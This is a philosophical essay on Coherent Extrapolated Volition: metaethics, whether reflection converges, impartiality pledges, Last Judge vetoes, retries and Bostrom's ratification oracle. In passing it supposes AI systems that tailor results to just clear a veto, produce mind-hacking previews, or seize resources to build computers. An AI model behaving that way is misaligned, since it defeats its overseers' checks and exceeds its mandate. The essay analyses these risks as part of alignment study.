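A team that wants to know whether it is wrong about uploading needs an answer from metaethics, the study of what people are talking about when they call something right. Moral realists, who think some things are right regardless of what anyone thinks, may treat humanity's reflective verdict as evidence, much as they would a scientific consensus. That evidence could be very strong if many people contribute to the verdict. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be correct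 about 98% of the time.

But extrapolated people wouldn't be independent. One machine would model all of them, and CEV has them grow up together by design, so billions could share the same error. They might also know what is right and not want it. According to Arbital, a valid moral argument need not be able to move everyone who understands it, since an AI that wanted only paperclips could follow every step and go on making paperclips. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, raise the similar worry that the correct moral view may be too alien to motivate people. CEV acts on what people would want, so a realist can't assume it would act on what is right.

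Arbital defends a different theory, in which "right", when a person says it, refers to whatever that person's own extrapolation would endorse. The person can still be wrong about what is right. Taking a pill that makes you want to murder people wouldn't make murder right, because the word refers to an extrapolation of your mind as it was before the pill. And if a trustworthy AI tells you that you wouldn't want to eat cows after thinking about it longer, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right.

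The AI in that example reports what you would conclude on reflection, though, while CEV reports what humanity would conclude. A builder who accepts Arbital's theory has reason to believe humanity's verdict only as far as the builder's own reflection would agree with it. In the first three rows of the table, mistaken builders are about twice as likely as a real difference in values, however reliable the machine is. The last row assumes that reflection reconciles people less often, which reverses that ratio. The team can't find out which assumption is correct by testing the machine for faults.

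Many philosophers find moral deference troubling even when the adviser is reliable. Someone who gives up beef only because an expert told them to may be doing the right thing without understanding why. For a related reason, Yudkowsky thinks a CEV should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning. He wants people to invent their own philosophies, since otherwise they may one day find that asking their extrapolated volition is the only way they have left to get guidance. This is a good reason for the builders not to change their minds on the machine's word, but a weaker reason to block the result, since they would then be deciding for everyone else based on opinions they know to be unfinished.

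### Is there one answer to what a builder would endorse?

The discussion so far has assumed that the builders are either mistaken or not. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that the question always has an answer. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something that today's Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe explains that this thing is a little like happiness, but probably not conscious. Today's Joe would rather create a world of puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

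If there were an independent moral truth, one could ask whether galaxy Joe had moved closer to it or further away. But if a person's real values are whatever comes out of reflection, the answer depends on which changes count as reflection. Carlsmith describes a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist may call its effect brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading the book. If the machine exposed every extrapolated person to that novel, the builders might say the extrapolation was faulty, and the extrapolated people would say the builders were mistaken. There might be no further fact that settles which side is right.

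Arbital's remedy is to allow only the kinds of argument that a person would endorse as valid, which excludes, for example, a pattern of spiralling pixels that hacks the brain. Carlsmith sees problems with using either the person's present standards or those they would adopt after reflection. Their present standards may conflict or be mistaken. Using the later standards is circular, because successful brainwashing would also lead its victim to approve of it. One could have ten copies of the person think for a thousand years and check one another's steps, but there is no clear reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years.

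Carlsmith concludes that an idealised self is an adviser whom a person may ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that produced it. By the same reasoning, the team could accept that it would one day endorse compulsory uploading and still refuse it now. This undermines the simple rule that builders should go ahead if they are the ones who are mistaken.

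Reflection can still reveal some mistakes. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, however much they disagreed about other things, so for him wanting to would be a mistake. The builders could look for the same kind of robustness. They have strong grounds to doubt themselves if compulsory uploading appears under every reasonable definition of extrapolated volition. If it appears under only one, the result may reflect a programmer's choice of definition more than humanity's values.

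### Would reflection bring people together?

More knowledge would remove factual disagreements, and Yudkowsky also expects hatreds to cancel out and love to add up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, he writes, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce one another. This gives some reason to hope that cruelty would lose influence, but it helps less when both sides mean well. For example, the team opposes compulsory uploading out of concern for the people who object, while supporters of uploading may want to save those same people from death.

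Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, uses Yudkowsky's own arguments about AI to challenge the hope that people's values would converge on reflection. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, so a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal could create a future worth almost nothing. If its goal left out boredom, for example, it might replay one perfect experience forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with that future. If they still felt that way after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard, giving them absolute power would be as dangerous as giving it to an AI that wanted paperclips.

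The argument depends on similar values leading to very different results when pursued to their limits. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, on a great deal in ordinary life. But if they could arrange the whole universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith illustrates this with Scott Alexander's image of train lines that share a track through the city but end on opposite sides of the map.

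Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that reflects on its jumble of drives to settle on any one of a huge number of consistent goals, because reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. Carlsmith points out that human minds are jumbled too. People resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that they are similar enough to converge on the same values. He calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

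That seems right as a criticism of anyone who takes convergence for granted, but it doesn't show that CEV would produce horrors. Carlsmith asks what one person's values would lead to if that person ruled the universe. CEV acts where many people's volitions agree, and Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to provide emergency aid and leave the rest of the future to them. Two people can want very different perfect universes and still agree about curing a plague. Carlsmith also thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips. The need for agreement offers less protection if extrapolated humanity uses its first decision to rewrite the rules, which Yudkowsky came to allow.

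Moorhouse and MacAskill are also doubtful about full convergence. If there is no moral truth, they argue, people with different starting points are unlikely to arrive at the same highly specific values. The values would have to be specific because, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues, most plausible moral views count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and there is little reason to expect more reflection to make them less demanding. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. But people who disagree about values have no shared test of success, as engineers did when they could see whether a machine flew. Missing the best future is also a much smaller failure than creating an abhorrent one, so these essays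 give the team more reason to expect a disappointing result than a horrifying one.

The two authors put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade, where groups that still disagree bargain to get what each cares about most. They warn, though, that threats and extortion could wipe out the gains. Partial convergence would also complicate the team's diagnosis. After reflection, the builders might welcome life as uploads but still oppose forcing it on anyone. In that case, they would have been mistaken about uploading but have a true difference in values about compulsion.

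A builder who can't tell whether reflections converge might defer anyway, as a bet. If they converge, deferring leads to a better answer, and if they don't, every answer is equally arbitrary and the builder loses nothing. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2021 essay replied that this is a good bet only for people who are still unsure what they value. People with firm convictions could lose something they think is worth fighting for. Rovner, a convinced libertarian, would risk more by deferring than Yudkowsky, who is less certain.

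## Can a builder sincerely promise to carry out an unknown result?

In his main argument for the impartiality pledge, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda builders whose convictions are much firmer than Rovner's. These are the Islamist programmers who adopt CEV expecting everyone to come to see the light of Islam, and they would still reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men. But he supposes that they are skilled enough to avoid the usual technical failure, which in their case would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and humble enough to fear ruining the future of Islam through a mistake they can't see.

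One of them imagines an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence and asks what advice would keep even him from doing terrible damage. A colleague says the American should study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there, but the American would never listen. They need advice that could rescue someone from a deep error he doesn't know he is making. The best way to persuade him to take it is to point out that he would want them to take the same advice.

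Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers advising him on how to build an AI. He thinks they would tell him to rely on his extrapolated volition rather than his present self. They would still worry that his mistakes would carry over into the extrapolation, so they would ask him to extrapolate everyone else too, since they couldn't hope to persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims. He would give them the same advice if they were building the AI, so he follows it himself.

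The argument only requires builders to notice that they would hate to see al-Qaeda follow the rule "write in whatever you are sure of", so it doesn't need a neutral judge of whose values are best.

### Why not pick the wisest people?

One critic of CEV would rather extrapolate the volitions of living winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes than those of all humanity. If al-Qaeda were choosing whose volitions count, the critic would prefer that it use everyone's. But the critic sees no reason to accept the same restriction, and is willing to judge al-Qaeda's candidates worse than humanity as a whole and Nobel laureates better. The critic argues that a life devoted to science takes a certain quality of character, and that scanning a small group's brains would be much easier than scanning seven billion. The critic considers leaving everyone else out a minor wrong compared with the joy and suffering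 at stake.

The choice of laureates is easy to criticize because they differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which the extrapolation would supply anyway, and because a lottery could produce an equally small group. When a reader argued similarly for relying on rare, wiser people, Yudkowsky replied that programmers who build in their own criteria for wisdom are "taking over the world by proxy". If even the best people aren't good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone.

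The critic's appeal to personal judgement is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's argument resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that people behind the veil choose principles of justice without knowing their own characteristics or circumstances. The critic objects that no such veil exists, because builders know they don't belong to al-Qaeda. But builders don't know which of their own moral convictions are mistaken, and neither do al-Qaeda's programmers, who think of themselves as nice people.

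That reply supports humility, though not necessarily the same amount for everyone. A builder can admit to being wrong about something and still have excellent grounds for thinking that women shouldn't be subordinate to men. Even so, if some builders allow themselves to act on their own judgement, others will claim the same licence, including builders with terrible judgement who feel just as sure.

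### A promise that nobody expects to cost much

Everyone in the story accepts the pledge expecting to like the result. The al-Qaeda programmers foresee a Muslim future, and Yudkowsky foresees an atheist one. He admits he doesn't know whether such cautious builders would have anything left to fight over. He thinks they would agree that they don't know the result, and "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care".

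This may be enough to start a joint project, but it shows little about what anyone would do after losing. Suppose one builder has a 90% chance of liking the result, and would run a disliked result only half the time. A second builder has only a 50% chance of liking the result, but would run a disliked one nine times out of ten. Both can truthfully say they are 95% likely to run whatever comes out:

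| | Chance of liking the result | Chance of running a disliked result | Overall chance of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First builder | 90% | 50% | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 95% |
| Second builder | 50% | 90% | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 95% |

Other people need the promise only for results the builder dislikes, since the builder would run a result they liked anyway. In those cases, the first builder is about as likely to break the promise as to keep it. The promise is therefore sincere only if the builder now intends to run even a result they would dislike.

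### Can you intend to do what you will have no reason to do?

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka describes an eccentric billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have that intention. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

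You would accept a day of illness to become a millionaire. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Because you know this in advance, you expect not to drink and therefore don't intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight fails too, because you would still expect not to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence, so a reward for intending something isn't enough to make you intend it. He allows that someone might form the intention with extreme difficulty, but *On the Rationalist* (2009), a later paper on the puzzle, attributes to him the stronger view that nobody can.

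A builder who makes the impartiality pledge also gets the reward early. Funding, staff and rivals' tolerance arrive before the launch, and running an abhorrent result afterwards doesn't add to them. (Whether builders would then deliberately break the promise is a separate problem.) The builder's intention is conditional on the result being abhorrent, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. Kavka had already found the same difficulty in conditional intentions when writing about deterrence. A country might benefit from intending to retaliate against an attack, even though retaliating would do it no good once the threat had failed.

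One reply comes from theories of resolute choice, which hold that a rational person can choose a whole plan and stick to it, without reconsidering each step based only on its future effects. If the billionaire can read your mind, your best plan is to intend to drink and then drink, which leaves you a million dollars richer and ill for a day. A resolute person would follow that plan and drink, so they can sincerely intend to drink.

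How much resolve helps a builder depends on how bad the result could be. Suppose the builders can't launch without a sincere pledge to carry out the result, and not launching scores 0. They have a 90% chance of a result they like, which scores 10, and a 10% chance of one they dislike. If the disliked result scores −20, the pledge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, so resolute builders would make it and keep it even if they were unlucky. If the disliked result scores −200, the average is −11, and they shouldn't make the pledge. The break-even score is −90. Below that, resolve gives them no reason to promise, even though the disliked result is unlikely.

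A builder can also create a reason to follow through, which Kavka's billionaire forbids. The billionaire's contract rules out hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or promising someone who won't release you that you will drink. Either would make the puzzle easy by giving you a reason to drink in the afternoon. The impartiality pledge is a promise of this kind. People who gave money or dropped their opposition because of it have a claim on the builder after the result comes in, so the builder can expect to have a reason to carry it out. Whether that reason exists in the worst cases depends on whether a promise to do something terrible is binding.

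### Promises to do wrong

A hired killer who has taken the money has no duty to commit the murder. One explanation is that a promise to murder never creates an obligation. Another is that the promise carries some weight, but the victim's life matters far more. Neither view requires builders to run an abhorrent result. If they refuse, they might owe their funders an apology or a refund on the second view, and perhaps nothing on the first.

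The killer knows from the start what the promise requires, but the builder doesn't. Herod's oath in the Gospel of Mark is a closer comparison. He swears to give a girl whatever she asks for, and she asks for the head of John the Baptist. Herod is sorry, but he has John beheaded because of his oath and the guests who heard it. Few readers think the oath justified the killing, so an open-ended promise seems to have a limit even when nobody states it.

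Yudkowsky says he wouldn't kill Steve for Fred, whether or not it counted as helping Fred, because a private citizen need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. He also thinks it would be proper for a CEV to decline some things that people coherently want, though he offers this only as one person's opinion.

An exception for grave wrongs causes trouble when builders have to apply it themselves. Al-Qaeda's programmers might regard a world of atheists as the gravest wrong imaginable. If they may refuse whatever seems gravely wrong to them, they can break the pledge with a clear conscience in the very case Yudkowsky wanted it for. If the exception covers only what really is gravely wrong, they have no right to use it, but they won't know that.

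So the exception is morally sound, but it is a weak reassurance unless the builders say in advance what it covers. If a team reserved the right to refuse torture, outsiders could roughly check whether it had stayed within those terms, but they couldn't if it reserved the right to refuse anything it found monstrous.

### Agreeing only to what you could honour

Rawls had a stricter standard for making agreements. The people in his thought experiment choose principles for a whole society, and their choice permanently binds the people they represent (Mandle and Reidy, 2015, *Strains of commitment*). They must be able to honour the agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case" (Rawls, quoted in Waldron, 2015, *The strains of commitment*). They shouldn't count on good luck and hope to back out if it fails.

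Rawls used this against average utilitarianism, which ranks societies by how well off their members are on average. *The Strains of Commitment* notes that the principle could require some people to lose their liberty, or bear great material hardship, for a larger total benefit to others. Someone who might end up among those people couldn't agree to that in good faith.

Builders who start an AI that nobody can recall also bind people permanently. By Rawls's standard, a team that knows of a result it would refuse to run shouldn't make an unconditional pledge, even if it thinks that result has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. This is stricter than averaging over the possible results, which can justify the pledge despite almost any bad result if that result is unlikely enough. Builders would only have to bear the strain of their commitment until the launch, whereas citizens have to live by Rawls's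 principles for the rest of their lives. That makes the builders' promise easier to keep, but if they were wrong to go ahead, they couldn't correct the mistake later.

But the standard would exclude nearly everyone if it were applied as a flat prohibition. Rovner couldn't agree to CEV, because a majority might abolish the freedoms he cares about, and a devout believer or an animal-rights activist could have similar reasons to refuse. Every alternative to CEV also has a worst case that someone couldn't accept, including an AI with the builders' own values and a race between rival projects. The standard is more useful for comparing promises. More people could honour a pledge in its worst case if it included a stated exception for atrocities. With that exception, the builders also wouldn't be promising something they already know they wouldn't do.

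### The outvoted democrat

A builder who has rejected the worst results can still dislike many of the others. The philosopher Richard Wollheim raised a similar problem about democracy in 1962. An excerpt in Futility Closet's *By the People* (2025) describes democracy as a machine that turns citizens' preferences into a "choice" of its own. Wollheim asks why a citizen who chose differently should feel obliged to accept the machine's choice. CEV would be a more literal machine, although it would work from what people would want on reflection.

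González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, sets out the problem in four steps:

1. A citizen believes that policy A ought to be enacted.
2. She also believes that whatever policy the majority chooses ought to be enacted.
3. The majority chooses policy B, which is incompatible with A.
4. She therefore believes that B ought to be enacted, while still believing the same of A.

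She could escape the contradiction by wanting A only if most people agreed. González-Ricoy compares such a voter to Mary, who orders whatever she thinks her friends will order at a restaurant. This works as long as some of the friends know what they want, but if everyone were like Mary, the group would have no basis for ordering anything. A builder who wanted only for humanity to get what it wants would be in Mary's position. When a reader asked Yudkowsky whether that was his moral philosophy, he said it wasn't, and asked where the recursion would start.

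She could also support majority rule only when it produces the right policy. González-Ricoy quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who holds that anyone with the power to put the correct assessment into effect should do so, even without the agreement of everyone affected. Builders would have that power, unlike most outvoted citizens, so a builder who agreed with Arneson couldn't sincerely make the impartiality pledge.

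González-Ricoy prefers to separate two questions. A is the citizen's answer to what would be best, and B is her answer to what should happen given that people must follow a common decision. González-Ricoy's example is the July 2013 coup that removed Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Some Egyptians may have opposed both Morsi's policies and the coup without contradicting themselves. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967) gives an early version of this solution.

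In the same way, the team that foresees compulsory uploading could think it monstrous and still sincerely intend to carry it out. Respect for a decision that belongs to everyone would give the team a reason to act, which was missing in Kavka's puzzle.

González-Ricoy gives reasons for this respect that don't depend on the majority being right. Fellow citizens may disagree reasonably, overriding them for their own good would be paternalistic, and a community has some right to make its own mistakes. But he assumes that outvoted people can keep protesting and campaigning, and that the decision affects only members of the community. An irrevocable launch might leave the outvoted no way to reopen the question. The argument about paternalism also counts against deferring on uploading, because a team that deferred to avoid imposing its will on the majority would let the majority impose uploading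 on people for their own good.

He accepts that the reasons for deferring can be overridden when a collective mistake is too egregious, or when it affects people who had no say in the decision, such as children. Both conditions apply in the example Yudkowsky uses to test his pledge.

### When most people would permit cruelty

Yudkowsky described an early version in 2004, in which only 20% of people are nice or would become nice under extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might vote to let anyone with a computer do anything they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the voters directly, and only the nice 20% would object.

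He didn't try to rule this out, because any fix would complicate the design and might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He argues that someone who tampers with CEV to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it. He also argues that anyone who calls humanity rotten is comparing it with something nicer, and that the idea of something nicer has to come from human minds, which is where CEV would get it. He asks if the programmers would be terribly ashamed of having meddled if humanity would have turned out kind after all. The critic who favours Nobel laureates answers that nobody should be ashamed of acting on their best estimate, even if it turns out to be wrong.

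Yudkowsky's later version on Arbital leaves no hope that people would turn out kind. This is the case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would want to create artificial people and hurt them, and he calls it the "selfish bastards" problem. Fred is funding the project, Grace is building it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. They belong to the 10% who are appalled, and they would stay appalled after full reflection, even after allowing for their wish not to push others around. Yudkowsky goes through their reasons for giving up control and argues that each one fails:

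- They can't appeal to fairness towards the 90%, because running the result would be unfair to the artificial people.
- They needn't fear losing the 90%'s support or betraying them, because those people weren't supporting the project or even permitting it.
- They can't say they are deferring to a wiser process, because by their own considered standards it isn't wiser.
- They can't rely on strong minority objections to prevent the outcome, because the 90% enjoy being masters enough to outweigh those objections.

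The point about fairness seems right, because the artificial people don't exist yet and stopping the AI takes nothing from them. Running it would create people who could then be mistreated. Nobody consulted them, and their treatment would be the kind of gross wrong for which González-Ricoy allows exceptions.

The claim about support depends much more on how Yudkowsky set up the example. He stipulates that the cruel majority gave the project nothing, but the team in the opening case made its promise to the public and a government as well as to its funders. Some of the 90% might have paid taxes towards the project, or dropped their opposition because the team promised them an equal say. They could fairly complain that the team broke its promise. But the promise still wouldn't oblige the team to create victims, any more than a client's payment obliges the hired killer to kill.

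Yudkowsky also stipulates that the extrapolation works and the builders are not mistaken. In practice, the builders would have to establish both, and they might find that the machine was faulty or that the minds on the computers weren't conscious. The example therefore shows that an obligation to proceed can end, but not that builders could reliably recognise when it had.

His remedy is to check the result against the contributors' own extrapolated volitions. If it fails, he would have the contributors answer any complaint by saying that nobody may use their power against them. If they would regret ever having built the AI, he writes, "fairness doesn't oblige us to run it."

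### Is a pledge with an exception still impartial?

It gives the builders' values more weight than anyone else's, and in that sense it isn't impartial. In the example, a few builders from a 10% minority can block what 90% of humanity would want, while an equally horrified person outside the project could not. "Our own power" is also an odd phrase for Yudkowsky to rely on, given his view that programmers have earned no extra say.

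The builder could reply that refusing to help is different from ruling. A surgeon who won't perform an operation hasn't taken control of the patient's body. The comparison is persuasive if the patient can find another surgeon. If only one team can build a safe superintelligence, its refusal decides the matter for everyone, at least for a while.

The al-Qaeda programmers are a better test of the exception than the surgeon is. Most people would be glad for them to follow the rule "stop if the result permits torturing beings who had no say", but much less glad for them to follow "stop if we would regret having built it", which is close to Yudkowsky's wording. The programmers might well regret building an AI that led to a world of atheists, even after reflection, and they could then switch it off without breaking their promise.

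The pledge keeps much of its appeal if builders add only a narrow exception that they would also grant to their enemies. Every team still follows the same rule, and no one gets to choose a replacement future. Most people today would probably accept an exception for torture, including some whose extrapolated selves would want that exception removed.

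## May the builders look at the result and refuse it?

An exception for torture only helps if someone looks at the result before the AI acts on it. But looking has its own drawback, which Arbital illustrates with its example of the ancient Greeks.

If the Greeks look at their mechanism's output and see a future without glorious deaths in battle, they will be horrified and want to override it. If they do, they might as well have written in their own values. A more scrupulous group refuses to look, to avoid that temptation. As a result, they miss a flaw that appears only when a superintelligence runs the mechanism, and the AI turns their world into paperclips.

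Letting the builders refuse the result would add safety, but it would also create a moral hazard by tempting them to take over the future. The invented numbers from the team's diagnosis roughly illustrate this tradeoff. Out of 1,000 launches, 100 machines would be faulty, 200 would be sound but have mistaken builders, 100 would be sound but reveal a true difference in values, and 600 would please everyone involved. Results in the first three groups look abhorrent 90% of the time. Builders who refuse whatever horrifies them would therefore stop 90 faulty machines and 270 sound ones, while builders who never look would run all 1,000, including the 100 faulty ones.

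Losing three sound results for each disaster averted is well worth it if a refusal means a year of extra checks, but much harder to justify if a refusal ends the project for good. The team could promise to refuse only faulty results, but their own values would affect what they saw as a fault, just as an ancient Greek would see a future without glorious deaths as faulty.

Looking at the result can also be dangerous. Arbital warns that the simulated future might contain things that hack the mind of anyone who examines it, in which case the viewer's approval would not show that the result is good.

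### One person and one bit

Yudkowsky thought that if the programmers appointed a Last Judge, they should choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. He wasn't sure a judge would be necessary, and he thought one would be hard to set up safely. He expected a better theory of safe AI to settle which checks a launch needs.

His rule that steering wheels are forbidden but off switches are not leaves open who can use the off switch. Any one programmer could be allowed to shut the AI down, the whole team could vote, or they could leave the decision to the judge. Suppose ten programmers each have a 10% chance, independently, of wrongly refusing a good result. If any one of them can stop the launch, there is about a 65% chance that somebody will. If it takes six of the ten, the chance is well below 0.1%. But a majority could outvote the one programmer who has noticed a real fault.

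The judge can answer only yes or no, because a judge who could send back comments would be helping to shape the future. In Arbital's stricter version, one volunteer tells the mechanism to proceed or stop, and if the answer is "stop", the programmers learn nothing else. Arbital suggests that, to guarantee this, the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

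If explosives killed any judge who refused the result, the builders couldn't find out what the judge disliked and design around it. But they also wouldn't know whether the judge had objected because the machine was broken, because the result was shocking but sound, or because of a true difference in values. The judge would also have a strong personal reason to approve, since refusing would be fatal.

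### How refusals add up to a choice

A team that has refused one result will usually want to try again, and Yudkowsky would let it. He suggests, among other ideas, that a second attempt could extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Either would be a large change to what the team promised. People who supported the project because it gave them an equal say would no longer have one, because the project would be extrapolating imagined people's values instead of theirs.

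He warns that builders who go through acceptable solutions until they find one that suits them especially well are "gerrymandering". He would allow at least three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but he would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen.

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂(*n*) bits, so picking one of three tries takes about 1.6 bits, and one of sixteen takes 4. The effect of more tries is easier to see as a probability. If each try independently has a chance *p* of pleasing the builders, the chance that at least one of *n* tries does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

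| Chance that one attempt pleases the builders | Within three tries | Within sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 15% |
| 20% | 49% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |

Builders who can refuse results until they get one they like may end up with a future they might have designed themselves, even if they never control the result directly. Builders who would like one result in five get what they want about half the time with three tries and almost always with sixteen. For builders with very unusual tastes, three tries roughly triple the chances of success and sixteen tries multiply them by about fifteen, but these builders will probably still be disappointed.

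The builders' attempts might not be independent, since each would normally extrapolate the values of the same people. Trying again can gain the builders a lot only if reasonable definitions of extrapolated volition give wildly different answers.

Repeated tries also weaken the safety check. Arbital warns that if a project made a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose a team's method always produces a faulty design and the judge misses the fault 20% of the time. By the same formula, the chance that a faulty design passes is 49% within three tries and 93% within twelve, so the judge's approval after eleven refusals should not reassure anyone.

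Yudkowsky thinks it is all right, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition of what humanity "wants" if the first yields no coherent wishes. The search should cover only a few options, test only for coherence, and stop at the first adequate answer. It also mustn't impose agreement where people disagree, and a Last Judge should check that the answer makes sense. For example, the AI might vary how far it extrapolates, try two different orders of evaluation, and then give up.

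This search doesn't favour the builders' tastes, because nobody rejects an answer for its content. Repairs could meet a similar standard. If the team that foresees compulsory uploading finds an error in its code that it could demonstrate even to people who want uploading, it can fix the error and run the extrapolation again. But if its only evidence of an error is that uploading is monstrous, starting again is a redesign, even if the team only pressed an off switch.

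### Giving the veto to wiser versions of the builders

A human judge can be as wrong as the Greeks were. By 2010 Yudkowsky was also looking favourably on extrapolating the judges' volition. He would have given a veto to the combined extrapolated volition of donors to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Donors would be weighted by the percentage of their income they gave, or by some other measure of effort. The veto could be used only once and would be their only power.

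Extrapolated judges would reject different results than human judges would. Donors would no longer object because of a mistake, but they would still object where there was a true difference in values. They would be less reliable at catching faults, since the same bug could corrupt both their own extrapolation and the one they were judging. Greeks who relied on such a veto might accept a future without glorious deaths, but a faulty AI could still turn them into paperclips.

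One reader worried that counting the percentage of income people donate would reward them for earning less. Someone who earns $50,000 and gives $5,000 has given 10%. If they took a job that paid $25,000 and gave $4,000, they would have given 16%, but the institute would get $1,000 less. Giving more would usually be an easier way to gain influence. A more serious problem seems to be that donors would get a say that nobody else has, and al-Qaeda's programmers would have donors too.

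Yudkowsky himself also noticed that, unless he changed the main extrapolation, it might tailor its result to just clear the veto. Arbital's later proposal includes a remedy for this.

### The contributors' vote

Arbital proposes this procedure for the "selfish bastards" case, in which 90% of humanity would want to create artificial people and hurt them:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody were going to check the result. If any extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI deletes that worry.
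2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They vote yes or no on everyone's result and can't amend it.
3. If they vote yes, the AI carries out everyone's result.
4. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out whatever in people's thinking would, given unchecked power, ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback, and if they approve, the AI carries it out.
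6. If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely. The builders rethink, or follow a plan they had agreed on beforehand.

The page leaves open how to measure a contribution. It could be measured by what someone achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or the fraction of their possible help that they gave. Suppose a billionaire gives $10 million, a hundredth of what he could afford, and a nurse gives $5,000, a tenth of what she could. He counts for 2,000 times as much as she does by the first measure, and a tenth as much by the third.

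Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. If Alice complains that the AI has excluded the part of her that would seize power and ignore everyone else, the builders can ask why they shouldn't exclude that part without consulting her. That part of her believes in one-sided action, so she can't object on its behalf when the builders act that way.

That is a good answer to a would-be tyrant, but the filter might exclude other people too. A kindly autocrat, for example, would look after everyone's welfare without asking what they wanted. Arbital's short summary suggests that the AI would keep him, since he has some concern for others, but the detailed version could be read as excluding him because he wouldn't extrapolate their values. The same might be true of the critic who wanted to extrapolate only Nobel laureates' values, and of anyone who would end slavery without consulting the slaveholders.

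The fallback is a redesign, but the builders commit to it before they know whom it will help, which makes it much harder to gerrymander than Yudkowsky's earlier list of possible second attempts. The procedure can end in everyone's result, the fallback or a shutdown, so it gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits, the same as three tries. The last step could undo this limit, because "rethink" might mean restarting the whole procedure, and the page sets no maximum number of restarts.

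### Aiming just above the bar

An example with invented scores shows what the deletions are for. Suppose humanity's majority and the contributors rate three futures like this, and the contributors consider anything below 0 too horrible to allow:

| Future | Majority's score | Contributors' score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 8 |

A majority that didn't know about the vote would choose A, which the contributors would refuse, but a majority that knew would choose B, which passes by a point. The contributors' wishes would have shaped the result even though they never voted no. Arbital attributes this kind of influence to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that works best given that others may predict it. An extrapolated person who reasoned this way could respond to the contributors' vote before it happened.

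The contributors could also be strategic. If they rated the fallback at 7, they would do better to wait for it than to accept B. A majority that foresaw their refusal would have to offer C, the contributors' favourite, so the right to refuse would be enough to get them the future they most wanted.

Arbital rules out strategic thinking on both sides. The majority proposes what it would want if nobody were checking. The contributors judge only whether that proposal is too horrible to allow, without considering whether the fallback or another attempt might suit them better.

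This seems to fix the haggling, but it creates other problems. In the example, the majority now proposes A, the contributors refuse it, and both sides lose B, which each could have accepted. It also means extrapolating people who know less about their own situation, when the procedure is supposed to work out what they would want if they knew more. And people behave decently partly because they expect to answer to others. Removing that expectation could produce a nastier humanity than the real one, and the contributors would then veto what it proposed.

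### Bostrom's preview

Nick Bostrom considers a similar check, which he calls ratification, in *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). Before launching an AI that would carry out CEV, the builders would make an "oracle", a separate AI that only answers questions, and ask it what the CEV AI would do. The oracle could show them pictures of the future and report how many sentient beings would exist, with their average, highest and lowest levels of well-being. It could also write intimate biographies of people picked at random and point out things the builders hadn't thought to ask about.

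This would tell a judge far more than a general impression of the future. If the lowest level of well-being were extremely low, for example, the builders could ask who was suffering and why. But the oracle might have the same blind spots as its makers. If they had failed to give it some part of their values, it might not know that they would want to hear where that part was missing. An oracle could also be dangerous itself, since it might create suffering minds in its simulations or seize resources to build more computers.

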